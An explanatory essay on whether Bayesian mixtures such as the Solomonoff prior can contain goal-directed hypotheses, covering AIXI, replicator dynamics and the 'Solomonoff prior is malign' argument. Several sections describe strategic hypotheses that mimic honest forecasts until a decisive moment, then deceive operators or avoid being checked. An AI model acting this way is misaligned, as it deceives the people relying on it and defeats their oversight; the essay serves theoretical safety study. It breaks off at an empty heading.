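# Can a Bayesian mixture of agent-like hypotheses have goals?

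## Bayesian mixtures and hypotheses that act

A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of many hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to what will happen next, and the mixture weights it by its starting weight and by how well it has predicted so far. In the theory of universal prediction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff founded in the 1960s, the hypotheses are computer programs, and the mixture includes all of them.

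Some of those programs plan. Suppose the operators of a dam use a mixture to forecast tomorrow's rain, and open the sluice whenever the forecast passes 50 per cent. One program in the mixture is a plain model of air pressure. Another simulates a planner that has preferences about the level of the reservoir and chooses that program's forecast. The operators see only the average of the forecasts. Someone who read the planner's code could find its preferences there, but it is much less clear whether the average has goals. Averaging involves no deliberation, and the mixture has no preferences of its own written down anywhere, although its output determines whether the operators open the sluice.

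### Weights

A hypothesis, in the formal sense, is a rule that gives a probability to every possible finite record of observations. Write $x$ for the record and $\nu_p(x)$ for the probability that program $p$ gives it. The program's prior weight $w(p)$ is a positive number, settled before any data arrive, and all the prior weights together sum to at most one. The mixture is then

$$M(x) = \sum_p w(p)\,\nu_p(x),$$

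and each program in the sum is a component. Once the record $x$ exists, Bayes' rule gives component $p$ the posterior weight

$$w(p \mid x) = \frac{w(p)\,\nu_p(x)}{\sum_q w(q)\,\nu_q(x)}.$$

The mixture's probability for the next symbol is its probability for the record with that symbol added, divided by its probability for the record so far. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that this equals the average of the components' own forecasts for that symbol, weighted by their current weights. So one can run the mixture a step at a time by multiplying each component's weight by the probability it gave to the symbol that just occurred, then rescaling the weights.

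Suppose a mixture has two components. The pressure model starts with weight 0.8 and puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent each day, and the planner's program starts with weight 0.2 and puts it at 90 per cent. The mixture's first forecast is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 42 per cent. If it rains, the weights become 0.57 and 0.43, and the second forecast is 56 per cent, which is enough to open the sluice. If it rains again, the planner's program has 69 per cent of the weight. A component permanently loses all its weight if it gives probability zero to something that then happens. Otherwise it keeps some weight, however small.

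### The Solomonoff prior

The prior weights still have to be chosen, and Solomonoff proposed setting them by program length. On a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, a program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A ten-bit program gets 1/1024 and an eleven-bit program half as much. The weights add up to at most one as long as no valid program is the beginning of another. In some presentations each program prints a single sequence, and in others it computes probabilities. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives both forms for a system that also acts, and notes that they are equivalent but not exactly equal.

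No computer can calculate this mixture. One obstacle is that a program may run for a million years without printing anything and then print exactly the record in question, and no general test can rule this out in advance. A deeper obstacle is that no computable predictor can eventually catch every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument for this in 1963, which Sterkenburg restates. Given any computable predictor, we can build an endless sequence by repeatedly calculating its forecast for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

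Solomonoff and, more rigorously, the mathematician Leonid Levin worked with a wider class of components, which includes programs that may never finish their output. With this class, $M(x)$ can be approximated from below. Running more programs for longer never lowers the estimate, though nobody can tell how far it still is from $M(x)$. A forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so its estimate can rise or fall with more computing. Sterkenburg concludes that widening the class does not escape Putnam's argument, because a generalised version of the argument still applies.

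Theorists have a decent reason to keep the ideal anyway. The mixture gives every record at least $w(p)$ times the probability that component $p$ gave it, so it can never do much worse than any single component, and this is the source of the bound on its total error. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) compares a related ideal to the minimax principle in statistics, which defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited and can still guide the design of real algorithms. The paper also describes a working agent built on that basis, with a much narrower class of components. Sterkenburg is more sceptical of the claim that the theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor and of its use as an ideal for machine learning.

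That dispute matters less for the question of goals than one might expect, because a mixture of twenty programs, two of which plan, is computable and raises the same puzzle. With the Solomonoff prior, nobody has to add the planning programs deliberately, because the mixture already includes every program that plans, each with a weight above zero.

The starting weight of agent-like hypotheses depends partly on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter recall that, when predicting computable sequences, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But the constant can be large. If a machine had a planning routine among its basic instructions, programs that plan would be short and start with a lot of weight, while without that routine they might start with very little.

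### Three ways to be agent-like

An agent-like hypothesis is a component of the mixture that contains a planner, or whose outputs are most simply described as serving an aim. The term covers three situations that are easy to confuse.

A component can model a world that has agents in it. For example, a program that forecasts a reservoir's level may simulate the farmers upstream, who draw water when their crops are dry. Simulating the farmers' plans improves the forecast. But the program computes its forecast from the simulation by a fixed rule, and the simulated farmers are not trying to produce any particular forecast. Any decent model of a society would be agent-like in this sense, which seems mostly harmless.

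In the program at the dam, by contrast, the planner is an agent that predicts by choosing a forecast. If its aims lead it to report accurately, its record may match the pressure model's for as long as anyone checks, and the posterior weights will not distinguish the two. The line between modelling an agent and using one to predict is also not perfectly sharp. A simulated farmer who worked out which part of the simulated world supplied the forecast could start manipulating that part.

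Finally, a component's output can be the system's action, as when the operators are removed and the mixture emits "open the sluice" directly. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a system of this type, a Solomonoff-style mixture whose components generate whole histories of actions and observations. A component can be agent-like without containing a planner. For example, a reflex that opens the sluice at four metres is agent-like if the simplest way to describe it is as preventing floods, which it may be. A component can also contain a utility function and a rule for choosing by it. In Ortega's account, these are subroutines like any other, and the mixture gives more weight to hypotheses that contain them when they make for a shorter and better-predicting explanation of how the world responds to the system's actions.

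### Action and observation channels

An acting component has to supply two sets of probabilities, one for what to do next (its action channel) and one for what the world will return (its observation channel). For one component at the dam they might include these entries:

- Action channel: after "water high", the action "open the sluice" has probability 0.9.
- Observation channel: after "water high, sluice opened", the observation "water falls" has probability 0.8.

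Given the history $h$ so far, the same program supplies both a probability $\nu_p(a \mid h)$ for each possible action $a$ and a probability $\nu_p(o \mid h, a)$ for each observation $o$ that might follow. As Ortega uses the terms, an action can be a long procedure, such as a whole experimental protocol, and an observation can be a summary of how it turned out.

Suppose the mixture also contains a second component with the same observation channel, but whose action channel gives opening the sluice a probability of only 0.1. If the posterior weights are 0.75 for the first component and 0.25 for the second, the mixture opens the sluice with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Ortega points out that this is equivalent to drawing one component at random according to the weights, letting it alone choose the action, and drawing afresh next time. The mixture therefore does not produce a compromise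 between the two components' actions. Because both components assign the same probabilities to water levels, no reading of the water level can shift the weights between them. Ordinary conditioning and the interventional update differ on whether opening the sluice should itself count as evidence for the component that made it likely.

Ortega deliberately does not divide a hypothesis into a policy (a rule for acting) and an environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also works with mixtures of whole universes, and only afterwards distinguishes a policy part and an environment part of the mixture. The alternative is to pair every policy with every environment from separate lists and multiply their weights. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare the two designs in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. When the weights multiply, a policy carries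 no information about the environment. For example, how a system operates a sluice is no evidence about how the river behaves. A mixture over joint histories can tie a habit of opening the sluice to a particular theory of the river, and if the weights take account of the system's actions, those actions can shift belief about the river.

### What "static" means

All the mixtures described here are static, meaning that the components' shares change but no component is added or edited. In the rain example, the mixture's forecast rose from 42 to 56 per cent although neither program changed its own forecast.

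A component can still be a learning algorithm. Its forecasts may improve as the record grows, and it may even model its own past mistakes. But its rule for turning a record into a forecast never changes, and in that sense no component learns or mutates.

Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, in whatever direction lowers the error. Each adjustment slightly changes the function the network computes, so a tendency that was absent at the start can build up over many adjustments. In a static mixture, by contrast, only the weights on the components change. If a planner holds most of the weight after a year, it was already in the mixture before the first observation, complete and with the same preferences. Saying that such a mixture has "developed" a goal can therefore only mean that weight has moved towards components that already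 had one, or that a pattern in the combined output has changed as the weights changed.

### AIXI, where the goal sits outside

The best-known ideal agent in this literature puts its mixture to a different use. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, chooses its action at time $t$ by a single formula, here in the version that Veness and colleagues give:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

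The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and prints exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$, with each program weighted by its length in the usual way. This sum is a Solomonoff mixture whose components are environments. The bracket adds up the rewards over the next $m$ steps. The alternating maxima and sums form the planner, which works through the possible futures, taking the best action wherever the agent moves and a weighted average wherever the environment responds.

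AIXI's components have no action channel. They can still be agent-like, since an environment may contain farmers or use a planner to compute its output, but none of them ever chooses what AIXI does. AIXI's aim is set by the bracketed sum of rewards in its formula, and would stay the same if one known environment replaced the whole mixture. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. Ortega's mixture has no such reward sum. Rewards, if there are any, are just another type of observation, and any purpose the system shows must come from the components' action channels and their weights.

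Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on its prior as well as on its stated goal. For any computable policy, however foolish, we can add to the mixture an environment that behaves exactly like the rest of the mixture while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as AIXI follows the policy, nothing it observes counts against this environment, so the environment's posterior weight never falls. If the environment has enough prior weight, AIXI will keep following the policy unless the rewards it expects from doing so fall close to zero. AIXI is still maximising expected reward, by construction, but an observer who saw only its actions would have little reason to guess so.

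## What posterior weight selects for

In the rain example, the planner's program went from 20 to 69 per cent of the weight in two wet days, although neither program changed. Similarly, one type in a biological population can become common by leaving more offspring. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the comparison helps to show what a component must do to gain weight and whether its aims matter.

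### Bayes' rule as a model of selection

Biologists use the discrete replicator equation to model natural selection in a large population. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $f_i$ its fitness, meaning the average number of descendants that each member leaves. The type's share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}.$$

The denominator is the mean fitness of the population, so a type spreads if its fitness is above the mean and shrinks if it is below. If $x_i$ is a component's weight and $f_i$ is the probability it gave to the symbol that just occurred, the equation becomes Bayes' rule, and the mean fitness becomes the mixture's probability for that symbol. Shalizi (*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, 2009) and Harper (*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, 2009) found this match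 independently. On the first wet day at the dam, the pressure model had a fitness of 0.3 and the planner's program had a fitness of 0.9. The mean was 0.42, so the program's weight grew by a factor of 0.9/0.42, from 0.2 to 0.43.

Only relative fitness matters. If every component gave a probability of 0.01 to what happened, they all predicted badly and no weight moves.

Bayes' rule is a simple case of the replicator equation. In nature, a type's fitness often depends on how common the other types are. For example, cheats do well only while there are honest types to exploit. Shalizi and Harper both note that Bayes' rule has no such term, because the probability a component gives to a symbol does not depend on the other components' weights. This is true of the formula, but a component could still base its forecasts on the weights. The record determines all the weights, so a program that simulated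 the whole mixture could calculate its own weight and choose its forecast accordingly.

A component also cannot give every outcome a higher probability than a rival does, because its probabilities must sum to one. If it gives rain a higher probability, it must give dry weather a lower one. Plants have no such restriction, since one may do better than another in both wet and dry years. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) prove a version of this for games in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*. They show that replicator dynamics with ordinary expected payoffs cannot have the usual Bayesian reading if one strategy is at least as good as another against every move by the opponent and better against some move.

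A component therefore cannot gain on a rival in every outcome. If it gains in some, it must lose ground in others, and its expected weight under the mixture's own forecast equals its current weight. On the first day at the dam, the planner's program has 20 per cent of the weight. That would rise to 43 per cent if it rained and fall to 3 per cent if it did not. The mixture gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58, so the expected weight is still 20 per cent.

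### Selection without variation

Natural selection can build complicated things because copying is imperfect. A patch of light-sensitive skin spreads, some later copies happen to be slightly cupped, those spread in turn, and after enough rounds there is an eye. In a static mixture, updating changes the components' weights but creates no new components. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation. Even "reproduction" is a loose term for it, because doubling a component's weight does not produce a second copy that could differ from the first.

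Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, studies evolution with mutation, where some of each type's offspring belong to other types. Mutation corresponds to the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, in which an observer tries to follow a changing state that can't be seen directly. In many such models old evidence loses its influence exponentially fast, and Akyıldız suggests that evolution is therefore closer to tracking than to learning. If mutation moved 1 per cent of every component's weight to the others each day, a component that had forecast terribly for years would keep getting some weight back.

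In a static mixture, the ratio between two components' weights is their starting ratio multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the symbols since. A bad prediction on the first day therefore counts as much as an equally bad one yesterday.

In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) warns that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but so does any process of proportional growth with rescaling, and many of those are not inference. The analogy between Bayesian updating and evolution also covers only pure selection in infinite populations. The products of evolution that biologists study come from selection and mutation together, so we can't expect a mixture to yield the same products.

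So a static mixture cannot acquire a strategy by reweighting. If none of twenty programs contains a plan to deceive the operators, or would generate one on meeting the right record, no component will ever carry one out. In the Solomonoff mixture, which leaves no program out, only the weight of such strategies is in question. (How much prior weight they get is a separate argument.)

### Weight as a bettor's wealth

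The same arithmetic appears in betting. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyse a market whose traders all follow the Kelly rule, which sets each stake to maximise the expected growth rate of the trader's wealth. They prove that the market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When the outcome arrives, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability the trader gave that outcome, divided by the probability the market gave it. This is Bayes' rule, with traders as hypotheses, their shares of wealth as the weights, and the market price as the mixture's prediction.

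Suppose the operators of the dam want to know whether a diver would find a crack in the sluice gate. A mixture gives weight 0.2 to an honest model, H, and weight 0.8 to a strategic hypothesis, S, meaning one whose internal planner chooses forecasts for their effects. S has copied H on every question until today. Today H puts the chance of a crack at 0.9 and S puts it at 0.1, so the mixture's forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

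The two components can be treated as bettors who share £1, with 20p for H and 80p for S. A contract that pays £1 if the diver finds a crack sells for 26p. Under the Kelly rule, H stakes about 17p, which buys two-thirds of a contract. S stakes about 49p on the opposite result at 74p a contract, which also buys two-thirds, so the market clears. If the diver finds a crack, H ends with 69p and S with 31p, which are their posterior weights.

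Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth, each with a fixed, randomly chosen belief about how often an event occurs. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event occurred, most of the wealth belonged to bettors whose beliefs were near two-thirds, and the distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the Bayesian posterior. Because the beliefs were fixed, the price moved only because money moved from less accurate bettors to more accurate ones.

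The analogy is partly misleading because the bettors in this model want their wealth to grow and choose their stakes for that reason, whereas a mixture's update rule multiplies the weights whether or not a component has any interest in the result. The rule treats a table of constants the same way as a planner. The model also assumes that each bettor ignores any effect of their own trades on the price, but the planner in S cares about the effect of its forecast on the average.

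### Selection for accuracy, selection of aims

The philosopher ElliottOber distinguishes selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. He illustrates this with a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves. The smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy produces selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because balls get through the holes by being small, whatever their colour.

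A Bayesian update changes the relative weights of a mixture's components according to the probability each one gave to the record. No other fact about a component enters the update. If a program with a good weather model gains weight because of its forecasts, everything else in the program gains weight too, including a planner's preference for a low reservoir. *The Credit Assignment Problem* treats Bayesian updating as one of many methods for turning feedback into credit, and points out that raw Bayesian updates operate on whole hypotheses. They cannot reward the weather model inside a program without also rewarding the planner.

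The clearest case is that of two components which have given the same probability to everything so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w(S\mid x)}{w(H\mid x)} = \frac{w(S)}{w(H)}\cdot\frac{\nu_S(x)}{\nu_H(x)},$$

and when the two probabilities on the right are equal, the odds stay where they began. Before the question about the gate, S had four times the weight of H, and it would still have four times the weight after a million days of agreement, although the planner in S has preferences about the dam and H has none. More data doesn't help unless it includes a question on which they differ. Their agreement on past questions also gives no assurance about the next one, because two programs can match on every record so far and be built to diverge tomorrow.

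Under some technical conditions, Shalizi proves that posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses whose forecasts diverge least from the real source in the long run, and that the others lose weight exponentially, at a rate set by how much worse they do. This holds even when every hypothesis is false. These results give limited support to the hope that, with enough evidence, the weight would settle on a true description of the world, from which we could identify the aims of any agents.

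One of his examples shows that a mixture can forecast well even if none of its hypotheses describes the source correctly. The source produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length, so a single 1 between two 0s never occurs. The hypotheses are all Markov chains, which forecast from a fixed number of recent symbols, and each assigns that impossible pattern some probability. Weight keeps moving to chains with longer memories and never settles on one. The mixture's forecasts still converge to the true probabilities, but at every stage the mixture wrongly implies that a lone 1 can appear.

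Posterior weight is evidence about how well a hypothesis forecasts the kind of data recorded so far. It can be indirect evidence about an aim if the aim would have led to different forecasts of those data. For example, if a planner wants a low reservoir and skews its rain forecasts every day to get one, the skew will have affected its score. The score won't reflect that preference if the planner has never acted on it.

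### How much a bad forecast can cost

The usual measure of a forecaster's errors in this setting is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit, 0.25 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. Losses add up over time, so the total loss of component $p$ on the record $x$ is $L_p(x) = -\log_2 \nu_p(x)$, and the mixture's is $L_M(x) = -\log_2 M(x)$.

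Recall that $M(x) \ge w(p)\,\nu_p(x)$. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

$$L_M(x) \le L_p(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w(p)}.$$

This bounds the mixture's total excess loss over the whole record, however long it gets. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives an exact version, which I find easier to picture as a budget:

$$L_M(x) - L_p(x) = \log_2\frac{w(p\mid x)}{w(p)}.$$

The mixture's excess loss over a component is the number of times that component's weight has doubled. No weight can exceed one, so a weight that starts at $w(p)$ can double at most $\log_2(1/w(p))$ times, which bounds the excess loss. This bound does not require any component to be right. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the same bound for their market, using natural logarithms, and stress that it holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary picks.

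H has a starting weight of 0.2, so its limit is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Suppose the diver finds a crack during a routine inspection that would have taken place whatever the forecast. The losses are then as follows.

| | Probability given to a crack | Log loss in bits | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| S | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Mixture | 0.26 | 1.94 | | |

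This one error has made the mixture lose 1.79 bits more than H, out of the 2.32 bits that the bound allows. If S does the same on a second gate, the mixture's forecast of a crack is already 0.65. If the diver finds a crack there too, the mixture loses only another 0.46 bits relative to H, and S falls to about 5 per cent of the weight. Under a rule that acts on any forecast above 50 per cent, S could have changed the decision on the first gate but not on the second.

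S could also have gained posterior weight by luck, rising to 97 per cent if there had been no crack. But if H's 0.9 is the true probability, S loses on average about 2.5 bits of log odds to H on each such question where it departs from H's prediction.

The bound depends on the honest component's prior weight. If H had started at 0.001, the bound would be almost 10 bits, and S could have held the mixture's probability of a crack below 50 per cent on four cracked gates before H had enough weight to prevent it. In a Solomonoff mixture, an honest program of 1,000 bits has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, so its bound is 1,000 bits. The bound also measures only surprise, so an error of 1.79 bits counts the same whether it concerned a crack in a gate or the colour of the diver's boots.

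All of this assumed that the diver went down. Suppose the operators send a diver only when the forecast reaches 50 per cent. H's forecast alone would have led them to send one, but the mixture's forecast is 0.26, so nobody dives and nobody records whether there was a crack. If H and S gave the same probability to what was recorded, such as "no inspection today", their weights stay at 0.2 and 0.8. S has changed the decision without losing any weight or using up any of the 2.32 bits, and it can do the same next month. The bound still holds, because the mixture had no loss on a question that nobody scored, but it gives no protection here.

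S may still lose weight later. If the gate bursts, and H had given that a higher probability than S did, H will gain weight relative to S. Whether the error ever shows up depends on how the unobserved fact is connected to what enters the record.

AIXI has the same gap. As Leike and Hutter note, it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a reason for the difference. A predictor gets its feedback "for free", because every hypothesis has already assigned a probability to what happened and can be scored on it. Someone who acts sees only the result of the action taken, not what the alternatives would have brought. Once a forecast determines whether anyone checks the outcome, the mixture has the same problem as someone who acts, although its update rule is still the one for pure prediction.

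### Does selection create a desire for weight?

People who discuss these mixtures often say that a hypothesis "wants" to score well, in the way that biologists say a gene "wants" to spread. As shorthand for "components that score well end up with more influence", this is harmless. Taken literally, as the claim that selection gives components a desire for weight, it is false. Reweighting leaves every planner's preferences as they were, and a table of rainfall averages can come to dominate a mixture without wanting anything. (Training by reward, which alters the system itself, needs a separate argument.)

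I think a weaker claim is partly right, namely that components that already act to keep their weight tend to outlast components that don't. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30 per cent every day, and the pressure model forecasts exactly that. Two planners both aim to have the sluice open more often. The impatient one forecasts 40 per cent every day. It loses on average only 0.03 bits a day relative to the pressure model, but this adds up to more than 11 bits over a year, and its odds against the pressure model typically fall by a factor of more than 2,000. The patient one forecasts 30 per cent until a day when the sluice really matters, and only then gives a false forecast, so it loses nothing in the meantime. After a year, the patient planner has nearly all of the two planners' combined weight.

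This effect is real, and someone worried about strategic hypotheses should take it seriously, because it removes the clumsy ones and leaves those that are hardest to detect from their record. But in Sober's terms, the selection was for forecasting 30 per cent, and patience was selected only because it accompanied those forecasts. The patient planner gained weight relative to the impatient one, but its odds against the pressure model are still the prior odds, because the pressure model made the same forecasts with no patience at all.

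Its survival also doesn't show that it wants weight. It may want only an open sluice and have worked out that it needs to keep its influence until the right day. A program without a planner that copies the pressure model for 5,000 days and then outputs 90 per cent would survive just as well until day 5,000.

Suppose, finally, that some component contains a planner that wants weight for its own sake. If its forecasts affect nothing and every outcome enters the record, it maximises its expected log odds against any rival by reporting the probabilities it believes, because log loss penalises exaggeration in either direction. A desire for weight and a desire for accuracy then produce the same forecasts, and nobody could tell from the record which one the planner had. The two desires lead to different forecasts when a forecast can change what happens or what anyone observes, as it did when nobody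 sent the diver.

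## Hypotheses that predict in order to influence

We chose to give the planner at the dam a fifth of the starting weight. In a Solomonoff mixture, program length determines the weights, so planners start with much influence only if some fairly short programs contain them. In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that some do, and that for certain records these programs may end up with most of the weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) restates the argument with rough estimates and answers to objections. A prior is malign in this sense if agents with their own values control a good part of its forecasts on questions that matter.

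These agents evolve inside a simulated world, so nobody has to write them into a program. They then discover which part of the simulation supplies the forecast and start to manipulate that part.

### From a short program to a deliberate forecast

A universe can take very little code to describe. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, the world is a grid of cells that are on or off, and one rule updates every cell from the state of its neighbours. Programmers competing to write short code have implemented it in 96, 39, 32 or 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts from the 6-byte version, which holds about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might give rise to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. He puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable.

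The starting pattern is the least certain item. People have found a ten-cell pattern that grows forever, and a twelve-cell one that copies itself in a variant of the game, but nobody has seen anything intelligent emerge from an eight-by-eight square. Intelligence might take a huge number of steps to appear. But the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize running time, so a program that needs longer than the age of our universe to run has the same weight as any other program of its length.

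Some of the reasoners who evolve there would also have to care about what happens outside their universe. Xu expects this because resources help with almost any aim, so reasoners who have already spread through their own universe may look for influence in others. Once they worked out that their physics is a short program, they would know that their behaviour contributes to the Solomonoff prior. If people elsewhere consulted that prior to decide which program to write and run next, reasoners who controlled the forecast could get them to write a program that shares the reasoners' values, or even one that brings the reasoners into existence there. Most civilisations may have no interest in this. If only one in 1,000 tried it, singling out one that did would take about ten extra bits.

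The reasoners must then find the people who use the prior. They have unlimited time, so they can simulate other universes, or study them in the abstract, and note which records people feed into a universal predictor before an important decision. People in different universes will use different universal machines, and the reasoners would concentrate on those for which their own universe has a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. On these guesses, the reasoners can ignore all other universes and decisions and put a billion to a trillion times as much probability on the records that remain.

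A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning events there into output. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Whoever could move iron to and from the Moon would control that component's forecasts. The rule is long, so the component has almost no weight. Reasoners in the Game of Life would look for shorter rules, such as one that reads a cell near the starting pattern, and they could write the same message in many of the places such rules might read at once.

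Finally, the reasoners write out the record that they expect the users to have, symbol by symbol, and so gain weight as any accurate forecaster would. When the decision comes, they write whatever continuation would get the users to do what they want. According to Xu, the code contains only some physics and a rule for reading a cell, and the reasoners devise the plan while the simulation runs, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. If the change of course were written into the code, the program would be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

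### What the intended model has to specify

The intended model, which should get the weight, simulates our universe and reads the data from the instrument that produced them. Xu uses an imaginary programming language to make it seem less strange that predicting the data by simulating another universe could take a shorter program. In this language, you must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost anything is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and call a command that runs it. Any safety features of the awkward language then make no difference, because nearly every short program bypasses them.

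The intended model is awkward to write because it has to specify where the data come from. To predict what a certain person will type, a program could simulate that person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. Simulating the universe may well take the shortest program, since the universe's starting state is probably simpler than the Earth's. But the program must also locate the typist. "Read the gauge at the dam" is a short instruction in English, but a program that begins with physics has no built-in concept of a dam. Naming one point at the finest scale that physicists consider meaningful, at one moment in the history of the observable universe, takes about 800 bits. The program also needs a way to turn the atoms at that point into 0s and 1s. If physics has random outcomes, the program must specify the ones that led to the dam's existence, which could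 take far more bits.

The reasoners also have to single out the same record, so they avoid only part of this cost. To work out how much they save, suppose an important decision depends on the gauge. Let the intended model use $P$ bits for the physics and starting state of our universe and $R$ bits for where and how to read the gauge, so that its weight is $2^{-(P+R)}$. Call a program plain if, like the intended model, it simulates a world and reads data from some place in it. Most plain programs read from somewhere useless, such as the inside of a star. Let $f$ be the combined weight of the few plain programs whose records feed an important decision that someone makes with this same prior. If the reasoners pick a target at random from those records, in proportion to weight, they pick the gauge with probability $2^{-(P+R)}/f$.

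Producing such reasoners takes $P'$ bits for their universe, $C$ bits for the output channel and $D$ bits to allow for the chance that they never try. Multiplying the two factors and dividing by the weight of the intended model gives

$$\frac{\text{weight of the reasoners' programs}}{\text{weight of the intended model}} = 2^{\,A-(P'+C+D)}, \qquad A=\log_2\frac{1}{f}.$$

$P$ and $R$ cancel. The bits for any unpredictable details of the record also cancel, because every program must include them. Predicting through the reasoners takes fewer bits overall if $A$, the number of bits they save by ignoring unimportant records, exceeds the number needed to produce the reasoners.

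Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes puts $P'+C$ between 80 and 8,000 bits. His guesses about machines and decisions give a saving of only 30 to 40 bits, which would leave the reasoners far behind. Most of the saving therefore has to come from the fact that almost no place in any universe supplies data to a predictor. Xu also estimates that the facts about the situation (that someone is making an important decision, with the Solomonoff prior, on a particular machine) amount to at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits, though he admits that this estimate may have the reasoning backwards. It looks too high unless the intended model is enormous, because the gauge's record is one of the important ones, so $f$ is at least $2^{-(P+R)}$ and the saving can't exceed $P+R$.

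An honest program could make the same saving by including an instruction to pick a record that feeds an important decision made with this prior, then continuing that record faithfully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the saving is 400 bits and specifying the reasoners takes 250. They then outweigh the intended model by 150 bits, or a factor of $2^{150}$. If the honest instruction takes 300 bits, the reasoners also outweigh the honest program, but if it takes 200, the honest program outweighs them by 50 bits. A formal definition of "important decision" is likely to be long, and so is a description of a universal prior in its own language, while some physics has a very short description, which favours the reasoners. But any universe that can host them must also be rich enough to support computers, so perhaps describing a computation directly is no harder than describing a universe where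 life evolves. Nobody has calculated either length, and informed people still disagree about this part of the argument.

### Doubts about the output channel

Life in the Game of Life would appear late, so a rule that reads a cell from the first step would output a great deal before anyone existed to control that cell. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the intended model has the same difficulty, since it also has to start reading at some late and peculiar moment. Large numbers can also have short descriptions, so "start at step $10^{100}$" is only slightly longer to describe than "start at step 0". A simple rule might also read a cell at every step, faster than anyone could compute a forecast, but the reasoners could compute all their forecasts before broadcasting any of them. If their physics doesn't let them control a cell that quickly, they can use the simplest channel they can control.

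A harder objection is that the reasoners seem unable to learn how their actions would affect the output. A standard universal machine does its working on one tape and prints on another, and nothing on the working tape depends on what it has printed. The reasoners are on the working tape, so however much physics they learn, they get no evidence about which part of their world reaches the output. And for every program that prints 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally long one prints 0 instead, so the reasoners seem to have no way of telling whether switching the cell on would make rain look more likely or less.

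The reasoners don't need to know how a program reads their message, because the users' record rules out programs that read it the wrong way. Suppose the record so far is 0110 and the reasoners want the next symbol to be 1. They write 01101 in the cell, on for 1 and off for 0. The program that reads the cell directly prints 01101. Its mirror image prints 10010, which disagrees with the record at the first symbol, so it has no weight left when the decision comes. No surviving program that reads this message forecasts a 0. The reasoners' ignorance reduces their weight somewhat, since many programs that contain them read the wrong places, but it doesn't reverse the direction of their influence. That influence depends on how easily a program can find the places they write in, compared with how easily one can find the gauge. The reasoners can write in thousands of conspicuous places, whereas the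 engineers who installed the gauge made no effort to put it where a short program would find it.

This reply seems to work, but the reasoners' motives remain doubtful. They would be using resources, perhaps for billions of years, on a project that never gives them any sign of success. They might also prefer never to deviate if they thought their world would end as soon as it produced a wrong symbol. They would be mistaken in the ideal case, where nobody is running the program and a wrong symbol only removes it from a sum. Xu gives two more reasons why they might not try. If people everywhere realise that the prior is malign, they will stop using it, and there will be nothing to influence. And if many civilisations with different values try to influence the same decision, their efforts may cancel. He replies to the second point that weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple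 universe may dominate. Otherwise, 100 equal civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that they seldom clash and each loses under seven bits of weight.

### The computing gap

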